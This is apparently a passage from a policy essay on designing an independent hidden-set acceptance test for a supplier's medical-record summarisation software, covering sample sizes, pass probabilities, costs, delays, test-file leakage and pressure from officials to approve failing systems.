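The hidden set has to be quite large. A borderline system that missed a diagnosis in one file in 200 would have an 8% chance of getting through 500 files without a miss (0.995 to the power of 500). With 600 files, the chance falls to 5%. But a test that allows no misses would also fail many good systems. A system that missed only one file in 1,000 would fail the 600-file test 45% of the time. If the agency used 950 files and allowed one miss, the borderline system would still have only a 5% chance of passing,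 while the good one would pass about 75% of the time.

Even this test might seem unfair to the supplier, because a system that missed one file in 300 would meet the requirement but pass only about 18% of the time. To reject fewer good systems, the agency could test several thousand files or accept a greater risk of passing a bad one. It should choose before anyone sees a result, because afterwards the engineers and the programme's managers would both have a reason to prefer the more lenient rule.

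The main cost is people's time. If two doctors each spent half an hour on every file, preparing 950 files would take 950 hours, and marking the summaries at ten minutes each would take about another 160. At an assumed $150 an hour, the doctors' time would cost roughly $166,000. Three testers at $200,000 a year each would bring the first year's total to about $770,000, before any retests. If the supplier charged $300,000 a year for each of its ten engineers, evaluation would add about a quarter to the bill. If it provided the engineers free to win a larger contract, the testing would look expensive, and managers would be tempted to cut it.

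The arrangement would also slow the project. An engineer who can fix a fault in an afternoon may have to wait weeks for the next formal test. The agency could let her install urgent fixes at once, with a short check on a small batch of files, and keep the full test for acceptance and major changes.

The hidden files could leak during testing, because the agency has to run them through the supplier's software, which may keep a copy of everything it processes in its logs. If the engineers can read those logs, they can see the test. The agency would need to control the logs during testing and replace some of the files after each round. It would also have to stop its own staff from using hidden files to reproduce a fault, which an official trying to help might easily do.

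The testers could also lose their independence in more ordinary ways. Testers who don't understand why the software failed will ask the engineers, and over time they may accept the engineers' explanations without checking them. The medical quality unit could occasionally alter a few summaries before scoring, for instance by deleting a diagnosis, to see whether the testers notice. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a similar concealed check on evaluators' skill.

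Senior officials could also defeat the arrangement by approving every exception. One written override might be sensible, but if the agency accepts the system after three failed tests, the supplier will learn that failing has no consequences. Under the contract, the agency could withhold part of the payment until the system passes, but a minister who needs the launch before an election could still order officials to pay. Smaller agencies may not be able to find three testers in the first place. They could share a team with other agencies, but each would still need its own doctors and files, and an official willing to delay the launch.
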